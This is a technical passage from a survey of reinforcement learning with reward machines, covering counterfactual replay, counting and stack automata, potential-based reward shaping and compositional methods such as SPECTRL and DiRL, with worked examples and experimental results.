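An earlier method by the same group, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate $q$ function for each machine state. If the values are stored in a table, QRM and CRM perform identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network with the machine state as an input. They did about equally well in the coloured-balls world, though CRM needed a larger network, with three layers of 1,024 units against QRM's six layers of 64. CRM is easier to combine with existing algorithms because it only requires adding the replayed steps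 to the training data.

### How much the replay helps

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM with ordinary learning on the product MDP. Both have the same memory, so the difference comes from the replay.

In the office world, the agents alternated between four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations, always without breaking a decoration. Over 60 trials, CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally and far outperformed plain Q-learning. When the agents trained only on delivering both coffee and mail, CRM still did better, but by a smaller margin.

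The second test used a grid modelled on Minecraft, with ten tasks. To make a bridge, for example, the agent has to get iron and wood in either order and then use a factory. The gap was much larger here, over ten random maps with six trials on each. Toro Icarte and colleagues say plain Q-learning is hopeless in this setting because the rewards are so rare.

The hardest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. It had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps and received a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap. The learning algorithm was DDPG, which handles continuous actions such as forces on joints. With CRM, the robot completed about nine laps on average by the end of training. A hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, reached about six. DDPG on the product MDP still did no better than random after 30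 million steps, which took more than three days.

Replay helps in the lap task because a robot that happens to reach A when B is due still generates the experience of reaching A when A is due. In a second HalfCheetah task, the robot had to pass four points and reach a fifth, F, where it received its only large reward. Until the robot gets to F, no machine state offers that reward, so replay adds little. CRM reached F in some runs but not reliably, and the hierarchical method did best.

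CRM learns in fewer environment steps, but each step takes more computation. Training on all ten Minecraft-like tasks took 49 minutes with CRM and 1.3 minutes with plain Q-learning. The extra computation is worthwhile on a physical robot, where each step is slow and may cause damage. It is less clearly worthwhile in a fast simulator, unless plain learning would never find a reward, as in the lap task.

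### What a finite machine cannot count

Reward machines can recognise exactly the patterns that regular expressions can describe, known as regular languages. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes that these include every formula of LTL over finite traces. For specifications over infinite runs, which reward machines cannot recognise, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends LTL and a different kind of automaton.

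Regular languages also cannot express unlimited counting. Suppose an agent sees the letter A some number of times, then B, and must then visit C exactly as many times as it saw A. When B appears, a machine with ten states must be in the same state for at least two of the eleven counts from 0 to 10, so it cannot distinguish those counts afterward.

If the count never exceeds ten, a machine with a state for each count can track it. Every training run ends, so in practice the count always has some limit. But the machine grows with the limit, and someone has to rebuild it whenever the limit rises.

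### Counters and stacks

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. Each transition can raise or lower a counter, and can depend on whether a counter is zero. The letter task then needs only two non-terminal states and one counter, which goes up at each A and down at each C. With two or more counters, such a machine can in principle carry out any computation. The paper also extends CRM by replaying each step for every combination of machine state and counter values, and proves that the extended method still converges to an optimal policy when runs have a maximum length.

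On a version of the letter task, an agent using one counting automaton learned to handle every count, and needed fewer steps than agents using reward machines with CRM. That comparison used a separate reward machine for each count, which favours the counting automaton. A comparison in the office world was fairer because a single reward machine covered all amounts of mail up to a limit. The agent had to collect a random number of letters, make one coffee for each recipient and deliver everything. It still learned significantly faster with the counting automaton, which needed three non-terminal states whatever the limit, while the reward machine grew as the limit rose.

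Varricchione and colleagues add a stack instead, a list in which the machine can read, add and remove items only at the top. In their example, an agent searches a maze for treasure and must return along the same path. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, the top item is the last move not yet undone, so the agent makes the opposite move and the machine removes the item.

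A path of 20 moves has $4^{20}$ possible stacks, about a trillion, but the policy needs only the top item to determine where the agent should go. An agent given only the top item learned to solve mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while one given the full stack solved only the smallest.

Counters can also store a path, as one large number. A counting automaton with plain Q-learning solved only the smallest maze, and with replay it solved none, because there were exponentially many counter values to replay. In the letter task, where the counter stays small, the counting automaton with replay did as well as the best stack agent. A more expressive machine is therefore not always better for learning.

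An agent that sees only the top of the stack can also miss useful information. In Varricchione and colleagues' experiments with a series of deliveries, a hierarchical agent that saw the next two items learned faster than one that saw only the next item, probably because it could plan its route.

They also tested whether an agent could learn to remember by itself. The agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then touch two others in an order that depended on the first eight. On the larger of two maps, agents without the stack machine failed, even with a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next. An agent with the stack machine succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode on.

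### Variables and raw states

Donnelly and colleagues specify tasks in the Runtime Monitoring Language, whose formulas can store values in variables. In their main experiment, the agent saw a number $N$ at A, visited B and C, and then had to visit D exactly $N$ times. One formula covered every $N$, and the agent learned the task for all values from 1 to 10. Counting automata failed above 3 only because Donnelly and colleagues had built them with no event for larger numbers. For $N$ up to 3, the counting automaton with replay learned faster than the agent using the formula.

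Variables therefore help mainly in writing the specification. Suppose the agent must go to C if it has seen A fewer than $M$ times, and to D otherwise. With a stored number and an "if", the formula stays the same size for any $M$, while reward machines and counting automata need about $M$ separate branches. But a stored number can take infinitely many values, which gives the product MDP infinitely many states. Tabular Q-learning is then not guaranteed to converge, and Donnelly and colleagues limited their experiments to finite ranges.

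Symbolic reward machines remove the need for a labelling function, though they do not add memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) puts conditions on the raw state, such as $2 \le x < 3$, directly on the machine's transitions, so the machine can run with standard environments, which output only a state and a reward. Someone still has to know which coordinates belong to the office, unless the program infers the machine from the rewards, as the paper's second algorithm does.

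When given the machine, Krug and Neider's version of QRM produced exactly the same results as the original, as expected, because each condition serves as a label. It learned optimal policies in a discrete office world and good but not optimal ones in continuous environments. They also trained a neural network without a machine in the continuous environments, giving it the last 100 states as memory. That was enough to cover every step of the tasks, but the network did worse than the agents with a machine.

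## Giving partial credit for sub-goals

A bonus for progress can make a task easier to learn, but it can also teach the agent to do something else. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because on each lap it collected the bonus while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

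*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the paper that explained the problem, uses a simple example with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Every move earns −1, except the last one, into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. If we add 3 for every move to the right, a step right earns 2 and a step left earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes right and back again. With enough time, repeating this earns more than reaching the goal. If we also subtract 3 for every move to the left, going right and back earns −2, as it did originally, and the added rewards still guide the agent toward the goal.

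### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which should be high if the state is promising. On top of the ordinary reward, the agent receives

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever function the designer chooses for $\Phi$. To prove it, add up the extra rewards over a run of $T$ steps:

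$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Arriving in $s_t$ adds $\gamma^t \Phi(s_t)$ and leaving it subtracts the same amount, so the terms between the first and last states cancel, leaving $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the run never ends, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows, provided the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the designer removes that term by giving terminal states a potential of zero. Either way, shaping changes the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, so a policy 0.01 short of the best shaped return is also 0.01 short of the best original one.

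Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy earn the most reward, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to check that they are.

In one of their tests, the agent had to collect four numbered flags on a grid in order and then reach a goal. The potential was

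$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected so far and $t$ is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of $t$, which gives the agent partial credit for a sub-goal.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner can get the benefit of potential-based shaping without extra rewards if the potential $\Phi(s)$ is added to its initial estimates. Consider two learners with the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with the estimates $Q_0(s, a)$, while the second receives no shaping rewards and starts with $Q_0(s, a) + \Phi(s)$. Suppose both have changed their estimates by the same amounts so far. The shaping reward adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first learner's next update.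 The second learner's update contains the same two terms because its estimates are higher by $\Phi(s')$ in the next state and by $\Phi(s)$ in the current one, so both learners' estimates again change by the same amount.

The two learners' estimates therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. So the learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as nearly all reinforcement-learning agents do.

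The result also explains how shaping can slow an agent down. If the initial estimates are too low, the first action the agent tries may look better than the untried ones, and the agent stops exploring. Wiewiora notes that such an agent may need exponentially many steps to find a goal. In a deterministic environment, an agent whose estimates start too high needs only polynomially many steps.

### The coffee machine's potentials

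Toro Icarte and colleagues compute a potential from the reward machine alone, without knowing anything about the layout of the office. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the label it wants at each step. They solve this MDP by value iteration, which sets every value $v(u)$ to zero and then repeats

$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{\sigma} \big[\delta_r(u, \sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u, \sigma))\big]$$

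until the values stop changing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the state with coffee, u₁, has a value of 1, since one transition completes the task. The state without coffee, u₀, is one transition further away and has a value of 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negative of these values as the potential, so $\Phi$ is −0.9 without coffee, −1 with coffee and 0 in both terminal states.

| What happens | Machine's reward | Shaping reward | Total |
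|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary step without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 | 0.09 |
| the robot picks up coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 | 0 |
| an ordinary step with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 | 0.1 |
| the robot delivers the coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 | 2 |
| the robot breaks a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 |
| the robot breaks a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 | 1 |

Some of these numbers look wrong. Picking up coffee pays less than waiting, and breaking a decoration pays ten times as much as waiting. But the returns of whole runs come out right:

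| Run | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| coffee on the first move, delivery on the fourth | 0.729 | 1.629 |
| a broken decoration on the first move | 0 | 0.9 |
| coffee on the first move, a broken decoration on the fourth | 0 | 0.9 |
| wandering for ever without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |

In the first run, the shaped rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, which discount to 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 1.458. Shaping raises every return by 0.9, which is $-\Phi$ for the starting state. A robot that breaks a decoration receives at once the reward it would otherwise have collected gradually by wandering about.

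An agent that is still learning does not know this. If its estimates start at 0, breaking one decoration makes that move look valuable immediately, while the estimated value of waiting builds up slowly. The agent may break many decorations before it discovers delivery. The theorem concerns which policy is best in the end and does not rule out this damage during training, which matters when training uses a real robot and real decorations.

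### One potential for success and failure

An obvious fix is to give the "failed" state a lower potential than "done", say $\Phi = -1$. Breaking a decoration on the first move then gives 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0, compared with 0.9 for wandering. The run is over, so no later step cancels the difference. This in effect adds a penalty for breaking decorations, and a robot that used to prefer a short route past them may now prefer a longer one. If the designer wants that penalty, it belongs in the machine's own rewards, where other people can see it.

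Giving all terminal states the same nonzero potential can also cause a problem. If shaping stops when the run ends, the leftover term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ depends on the run's length, so it favours either short or long runs. Setting all terminal potentials to zero avoids both problems.

### Why shaping helped on grids and hurt elsewhere

Toro Icarte and colleagues added these potentials to plain Q-learning, the replay method CRM, and their hierarchical method. In the office world and the Minecraft-like grid, shaping improved Q-learning and CRM but not the hierarchical method. The hierarchical method did worse with shaping in the office world, and the researchers could not establish why. In the world of coloured balls, where positions are continuous and neural networks replace the table of values, shaping made all three methods worse when they trained on several tasks. Shaping added almost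 nothing to the running time in any of these environments.

Wiewiora's equivalence suggests an explanation. In the grid experiments, every estimate started at 2. For the coffee task, adding the shaping rewards is equivalent to starting at 1.1 without coffee and at 1 with it. No policy can earn more than 1, so the shaped learner starts with less overestimation to correct. A neural network's estimates usually start near 0, where the same potentials are equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1, which is too low. With the opposite sign, $\Phi = +v$, they would be equivalent to starting at 0.9 and 1. Breaking a decoration would then give an immediate shaping reward of −0.9 or −1, though the ranking of policies would be the same. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test this explanation.

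Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much the starting estimates matter. If all estimates start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, the first update after an ordinary step raises the estimate only if the shaped reward is greater than $(1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}$. Good shaping rewards are above this threshold for steps forward and below it for all others. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 × 25 grid, using the true optimal value of each state as the potential, which should be ideal. Even so, Q-learning failed to converge in 100,000 steps when its estimates started at −1 or at 1. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took a long time to settle. Starting them at 0.01 removed that delay.

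Choosing the starting estimates of a neural network is difficult, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding $b/(\gamma - 1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state adds $b$ to every reward except the last. They set $b$ to cancel the mismatch between the environment's reward per step, $r$, and the starting estimates:

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r$$

They tested the shift with a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning, using ten training runs per setting. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill and loses 1 per step, so the formula gives a shift of about 1. Agents with this shift learned the best policies most reliably. Agents with shaping but no shift also learned to solve the task, but agents with other shifts or without shaping did not do so reliably. In Cart Pole, where each step earns 1, agents with a zero or negative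 shift learned faster than agents without shaping, and any positive shift ruined the policy.

The shift also risks rewarding agents for running out of time. A run that hits its time limit has to end with a potential of zero, like any other. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $b = 1$, the shift alone then adds 20 to the reward for the final step, even if the agent is far from the goal. On a grid where each step gave a reward of $-1$, some agents learned the task very quickly, while others kept returning to a place where an earlier run had timed out.

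### Credit for getting closer

The potential from a reward machine changes only when the machine changes state. Before the robot has coffee, a step towards it and a step away from it both give a reward of 0.09, so the robot still has to find the coffee by chance. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* describes a potential that also measures progress within each stage.

The method starts from recorded runs with a label for every step. For each proposition, and for the negation of each, it trains a value function that estimates how quickly and how surely an agent could make it true. The value is near 1 when the proposition is within easy reach and near 0 when it is remote. For a machine transition with condition $\varphi$, the method combines these values into a single value $V_\varphi(s)$, using the maximum for "or" and the minimum for "and". The value of being in state $s$ with the machine in $u$ is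 then approximately

$$V(s, u) \approx \max_{(u', \varphi, r)} V_\varphi(s)\,\big(r + \gamma\, v(u')\big)$$

where the maximum runs over the transitions out of $u$, and $v(u')$ comes from value iteration on the machine. This number serves as the potential. With $n$ propositions, $2n$ learned functions are enough to build a potential for any task that a reward machine over those propositions can express.

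The approximation has known errors. The maximum can underestimate "or", because reaching one of two places may be easier than reaching either one in particular. The minimum can overestimate "and". For example, if a red square and a blue triangle are next to the robot, the potential for "red and triangle" will be high even if no red triangle exists. Under the theorem, such errors can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best.

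The experiments, however, gave up that guarantee by omitting the discount factor on $v'$. They used $\lambda(v' - v)$ as the shaping reward, where $v$ and $v'$ are the potentials before and after the step and $\lambda$ is a weight. This did significantly better than the standard formula in every case. Müller and Kudenko's analysis suggests a reason. When potentials are positive, the standard formula gives a negative reward for any improvement smaller than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 0.9, that threshold is about 0.009, and a single small movement of a robot arm may well fall below it. Without the discount, every improvement earns a positive reward. But the change is equivalent to adding $\lambda(1-\gamma)v'$ to the standard shaping reward at every step, and this extra term rewards the agent for staying in a promising state.

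The tests compared this potential with no shaping and with a potential based only on the machine's state. They used an 8 × 8 grid with coloured shapes and a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, adapted from Meta-World, a standard collection of robot-arm tasks. The scores are average returns over five training runs:

| Task | No shaping | Machine state only | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
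| Grid: visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: visit red, blue and green objects in order, avoiding triangles | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Arm: hold up the red box for as long as possible | 0 | 0 | 1538 |
| Arm: uncover the green box if it is in a closed drawer, then lift it | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

On the grid, random movement often leads to a coloured object, so credit for changes of machine state is nearly enough. But an arm that moves at random almost never opens a drawer or lifts a box, so the machine stays in its first state. The compositional potential also had an advantage because it used value functions trained on 350 recordings of a person steering the arm, while the other two agents used those recordings only to learn the labels. It did more than reproduce the recordings, since the best recording scored 736 on the first arm task, less than half of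 what the trained agents achieved.

### Potentials from a model that compares pictures

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) replaces the labelled recordings with a vision language model, which takes images and text as input. The model receives a one-line description of the goal and two pictures from the simulator, and chooses the picture closer to the goal. A neural network learns a score from these choices, and the score is mapped to a potential between 0 and 0.9. The upper limit is below the goal's reward of 1, so the agent still gains from reaching the goal after the potential is subtracted. The network can keep learning throughout training because the guarantee also holds for potentials that change over time. *APF+* (2025) also learns a potential from the agent's own experience, in high-dimensional games.

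Müller and Kudenko tested seven tasks with simulated robot arms, and the learned potential sped up learning on all of them, though only slightly on two. For five of the tasks, they also tried adding a learned score directly to the reward, without the potential formula. This helped with opening a window and a microwave, but it hindered learning on the other three tasks, where agents could settle on poor policies.

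The gains were smallest for opening a drawer and opening a door, where the model chose correctly 48 and 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Even on these tasks, the shaped agents did no worse than agents that received only the goal reward. Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program that always gave the wrong answer. The agents were slow at first but still learned to open the door. An error in a potential therefore slows training but does not change what the agent ends up doing, as an error in an ordinary bonus can.

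### Credit that the agent keeps

Under potential-based shaping, a robot that reaches q and then fails receives the same total bonus as one that never left the start. This protects the optimal policy, but it also makes the bonus useless to an algorithm that learns only from the total reward of each run. SPECTRL uses such an algorithm, augmented random search, which randomly changes the policy's parameters and compares the resulting totals.

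SPECTRL's partial credit therefore works differently: the agent keeps it. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) reserves the word "shaping" for the potential-based kind, but Jothimurugan and colleagues use it in the wider sense. Without shaping, a run that does not reach a final state of the task monitor scores minus infinity. With shaping, a run that gets stuck in a non-final monitor state $q_T$ scores

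$$\tilde R_s = \max_{i \le j < T} \alpha(s_j, q_T, v_j) + 2C_u\,(d_{q_T} - D) + C_\ell$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how close the robot is to leaving its current monitor state. While the robot is looking for q, for example, $\alpha$ is 1 minus the distance to q. The maximum selects the closest approach since step $i$, when the monitor entered $q_T$, and $v_j$ holds the register values at step $j$. The depth $d_{q_T}$ is the length of the longest path from the start state to $q_T$, and $D$ is the greatest depth of any state. $C_u$ is an upper bound on the size of $\alpha$, and $C_\ell$ is a number below the reward of any run that reaches a final state. Runs that reach a final state keep their original reward.

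Since $\alpha$ lies between $-C_u$ and $C_u$, the factor $2C_u$ gives each depth its own band of scores. With $C_u = 1$, $C_\ell = 0$ and $D = 3$, runs stuck at depth 0 score between −7 and −5, those at depth 1 between −5 and −3, and those at depth 2 between −3 and −1. Completed runs score above 0. A run that reaches a greater depth never scores less than one that stops earlier. Shaping also preserves the order of any two runs whose original scores differ.

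In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a deterministic policy produces a single run, so preserving the ranking of runs also preserves the best policy. When outcomes are random, the ranking of two policies by average score can reverse even if the ranking of runs does not. In the example above, with a closeness of 0 for every failed run and a reward of 1 for every success, a policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise fails at depth 0, scoring −6, averages −1.8. A policy that succeeds only 50 per cent of the time but otherwise fails at depth 2, scoring −2, has a higher average of −0.5.

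$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-6) = -1.8 \qquad\qquad 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = -0.5$$

Training would favor the second policy, although the first completes the task more often. Realistic distances widen the gap. In SPECTRL's tests, the first sub-goal can be 10 units from the start, so $\alpha$ begins at −9 and $C_u$ must be at least 9. With $D = 3$, an early failure would score −54, while a success can score at most 1. Potential-based shaping cannot reverse the policies' ranking in this way, because it changes both averages by the same amount.

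### SPECTRL with and without shaping

The seven navigation tasks ranged from a single sub-goal to a chain of five, all with an obstacle to avoid. Random noise disturbed the robot's movements, so the guarantee for deterministic environments did not apply. SPECTRL still learned policies that completed each task at least 97 per cent of the time. The reversal in the example can occur only when policies often fail, so these tests provide little evidence about tasks in which even the best policy fails regularly.

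Jothimurugan and colleagues also ran SPECTRL without the credit for unfinished runs. Completed runs still received graded scores, but the algorithm could learn nothing until a random policy happened to complete the whole task. The credit mattered most in the chains of three, four and five sub-goals. For each task, the learning curves average three of five training runs, excluding the best and the worst.

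In another test, a cart had to move right to position 0.5 and then back to 0 while keeping its pole within 12 degrees of upright. SPECTRL learned this faster than an agent rewarded with the formula's TLTL score, and a method designed for tasks with constraints did not learn it. In SPECTRL, each state of the task monitor has its own small neural network that chooses the robot's actions, but all the networks train together on the reward for the whole run.

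## Learning one policy per sub-task and chaining them

In SPECTRL, a robot that reaches q and then crashes on the way to p receives a single score for the whole run, which doesn't identify the network that needs to change. The alternative is to give each sub-task its own policy and reward, then run the trained policies one after another. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* does this with an algorithm named DiRL, which first turns the formula into an abstract graph. The nodes are regions the agent may have to reach, and the edges are the sub-tasks of getting from one region to the next. DiRL then trains policies for the edges and searches for the chain of policies most likely to complete the task.

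### From formula to abstract graph

Each SPECTRL construct has its own rule for building the graph:

| Construct | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|
| achieve b | creates a start node, a node for the region where b is true, and an edge between them |
| φ ensuring b | keeps the graph of φ, but b must now hold throughout every edge and in every sub-goal region |
| φ₁ ; φ₂ | removes the start node of φ₂'s graph and draws its outgoing edges from every final node of φ₁'s graph instead |
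| φ₁ or φ₂ | merges the start nodes of the two graphs |

For the q-then-p robot, the result is a chain of two edges, one from the start to q and one from q to p. Both edges have the constraint "avoid O and keep some fuel". If the two halves of a sequence have different constraints, the agent can obey the first constraint for a while on the edge that joins them and then switch to the second, because the formula does not specify when to switch.

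A run satisfies the formula exactly when it follows some path from the start node to a final node and meets the constraint on each edge. The graph has at most one more node than the formula has constructs, and it contains no loops because SPECTRL has none.

### Finding a route through nine rooms

The paper's main example is a 3 × 3 grid of rooms. The agent starts in the bottom-left room and must visit either the top-left room $S_1$ or the bottom-right room $S_2$, and then the top-right room $S_3$. It must also avoid an obstacle O in the room between the start and $S_1$:

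$$((\text{achieve reach } S_1\ \text{or achieve reach } S_2)\,;\ \text{achieve reach } S_3)\ \text{ensuring avoid } O$$

The graph has four edges and two routes. Walls in the building block the direct way from $S_2$ to $S_3$, but the graph doesn't show them. The two routes therefore look equally good in the graph, and DiRL has to learn about the blockage through training.

Suppose the trained policies succeed with these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

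| Edge | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| start → S₁ | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| S₁ → S₃ | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| start → S₂ | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| S₂ → S₃ | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The route through $S_1$ succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the route through $S_2$ with probability 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099. An agent that picks the easier first step therefore fails about 90% of the time.

The cost of an edge is minus the natural logarithm of its success probability, $c(e) = -\log P(e)$. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the route with the highest product of probabilities is also the route with the lowest total cost. Costs are never negative, which allows DiRL to use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The algorithm always extends the search from the nearest node that it has not yet processed. An ordinary route planner knows the lengths of its roads in advance,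 but DiRL has to train a policy to find out what an edge costs, so it trains one only when the search needs it:

1. DiRL trains policies for start → S₁ and start → S₂ and measures how often each succeeds.
2. $S_2$ is the nearest node, at a cost of 0.010. DiRL trains S₂ → S₃, which puts $S_3$ at a total cost of 2.313.
3. $S_1$, at 0.051, is now the nearest unprocessed node. DiRL trains S₁ → S₃ and finds a cheaper way to $S_3$, at 0.157.
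4. $S_3$ is the nearest node left and completes the task, so the search stops and returns the route through $S_1$.

Here DiRL trained all four edges. If the edge from start to $S_2$ had succeeded only 80 per cent of the time, $S_2$ would have had a cost of 0.223. The search would have reached $S_3$ through $S_1$ first, so DiRL would never have trained the hopeless edge from $S_2$.

### Training an edge from the right starting states

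In its basic form, the reward for an edge is 1 if the agent reaches the next region without breaking the constraint, and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, DiRL used a denser reward, based on the scores from SPECTRL's quantitative semantics. With $b$ for the target and $c$ for the constraint, each step into a state $s'$ earns

$$\rho(b, s') + \min\{0,\ \rho(c, s')\}$$

The first term rewards the agent for being near the target, and the second penalizes it only while it is violating the constraint. Because the two terms are added, the agent can trade one off against the other. A step taken 5 units from the target gets a reward of −4, while being 0.5 units inside an obstacle subtracts only another 0.5, so the agent may collect more reward by clipping the obstacle than by going around it. The edge's weight still depends on whether the policy actually succeeds, so a policy that clips the obstacle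 gives its edge a high weight, and the search will avoid that edge if there is a better route.

DiRL also has to choose the starting states for training each policy. The policy for $S_1 \to S_3$ could train from random points in $S_1$, but the policy before it may always arrive in the same corner, and a policy that has rarely trained from that corner may fail there. DiRL therefore runs the best chain it has found to $S_1$, records where the successful runs arrive, and trains the next policy from those states. Every policy in the finished chain then starts from the same distribution of states as in training.

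The drawback is that the weight of an edge now depends on the route the agent took to reach it. Dijkstra's algorithm always finds the shortest path when weights are fixed, but here it is only a heuristic. Suppose one route reaches a room with probability 0.95 but ends in an awkward corner, from which the next sub-task succeeds with probability 0.5. Another reaches the room with probability 0.90 and ends beside the right door, from which the next sub-task succeeds with probability 0.99. DiRL keeps the first route because it is more likely to reach the room, so its overall probability of success is 0.475 instead of 0.891.

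### The guarantee

If the chosen path has total cost $c$, the chain of policies $\pi$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \pi}(\tau \models \phi)\ \ge\ e^{-c} = \prod_j P(e_j)$$

For the route through $S_1$, this gives a probability of at least $e^{-0.157} \approx 0.855$. The bound follows from multiplying the probabilities of completing each edge along the path, starting each edge from wherever the previous one ended. DiRL measures each probability from those states, so the product is exactly the probability of completing the chosen sub-tasks in order, with each new sub-task beginning as soon as the agent enters the region.

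The satisfaction probability can be higher because a run may also satisfy the formula in some other way. For example, an agent heading for $S_1$ might miss it, pass through $S_2$ and end up in $S_3$, which fails the first sub-task on its route but still satisfies the formula. DiRL estimates each $P(e_j)$ from a sample of runs, so the computed bound is also an estimate.

### Sixteen rooms and a robot arm

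The main experiments used a 4 × 4 grid of rooms, with tasks built from segments. In each segment, the agent had to reach the room at the opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms by way of either of the other two corners. The five specifications ranged from half a segment to four segments in a row, always with obstacles to avoid. Over ten runs, DiRL quickly learned good policies for all five. The five baselines were a policy trained on the TLTL score, the hierarchical method for reward machines, QRM, SPECTRL, and R-AVI, which also plans over regions but retrains its edge policies many times. No baseline learned any specification beyond the second, which has one segment. DiRL also learned all five tasks when some of the doors were blocked.

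In the nine-room tests, most of the other methods could handle a simple choice between two corners. When the task continued to the top-right room, so that only one of the corners was useful, all of them failed except R-AVI. R-AVI failed too when an obstacle also made the useful corner harder to reach than the other.

The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. This saves many training steps because the number of routes grows much faster than the number of edges. A task with ten segments has 40 edges but 1,024 routes.

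The saving depends on being able to restart the simulator from any state DiRL has already seen, which lets it practise the tenth sub-task without first completing the other nine. This is rarely possible on a physical robot. The paper suggests running the earlier policies to reach the starting point, but then each attempt at the tenth sub-task includes the nine before it, and the total number of steps grows roughly with the square of the length of the chain.

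The second set of tests used a simulated robot arm with 25 state variables. In the first task, the arm had to move its open gripper to just above a block, hold the block, lift it and take it to a random place. The second task fixed the place, and the third let the arm choose between two pairs of destinations. Over five runs, DiRL learned all three tasks, though the third took somewhat longer. The other methods were ineffective. The first three sub-goals are instructions for grasping, which someone who cared only about where the block ends up would not think to write, so the person who wrote the specification helped DiRL. The other methods worked from the same tasks, so that help does not explain why DiRL did better.

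Besides restarts, the one limitation the paper names is that DiRL follows the same route from a region regardless of where the agent is within it. In a large room with two exits, the best next sub-goal may depend on which exit is closer, but DiRL cannot take that into account.

### Spending less time on hopeless sub-tasks

DiRL trains every edge for a number of steps that the user sets in advance. The user therefore has to guess how hard the sub-tasks are, and a blocked edge such as S₂ → S₃ takes its full share of training. Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the training into short sessions instead. Before each session, a program called the teacher chooses a sub-task, usually the one with the highest estimated return and occasionally a random one. After the session, it updates its estimate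 for that sub-task with the average return $g$ that the agent obtained:

$$Q(e) \leftarrow \alpha\, g + (1-\alpha)\, Q(e)$$

An edge counts as learned when its success rate passes a threshold and its return stops improving. The teacher then adds the edges that follow it and drops any sub-task that could only lead to the node the agent can now reach. The agent reaches the start of a new sub-task by running the policies it has already learned, so the method does not need restarts from arbitrary states.

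In the main test, an agent on a grid had to pick up either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal while avoiding lava. These are averages over ten trials:

| Method | Training steps (millions) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task sampling | 2.72 | 0.96 |
| DiRL, but leaving each edge once it is learned | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| DiRL | 5.47 | 0.94 |
| QRM | 50 | 0.05 |

Letting the agent begin each sub-task where it finished the last one, instead of returning it to the start, reduced the steps a little further, to 2.45 million. This is a factor of two fewer than DiRL needed, and the modified DiRL shows that about half of the saving comes from stopping training on an edge once it is learned. Shukla and colleagues describe the savings as orders of magnitude, which may be fair for QRM, since it had hardly learned anything after 50 million steps.

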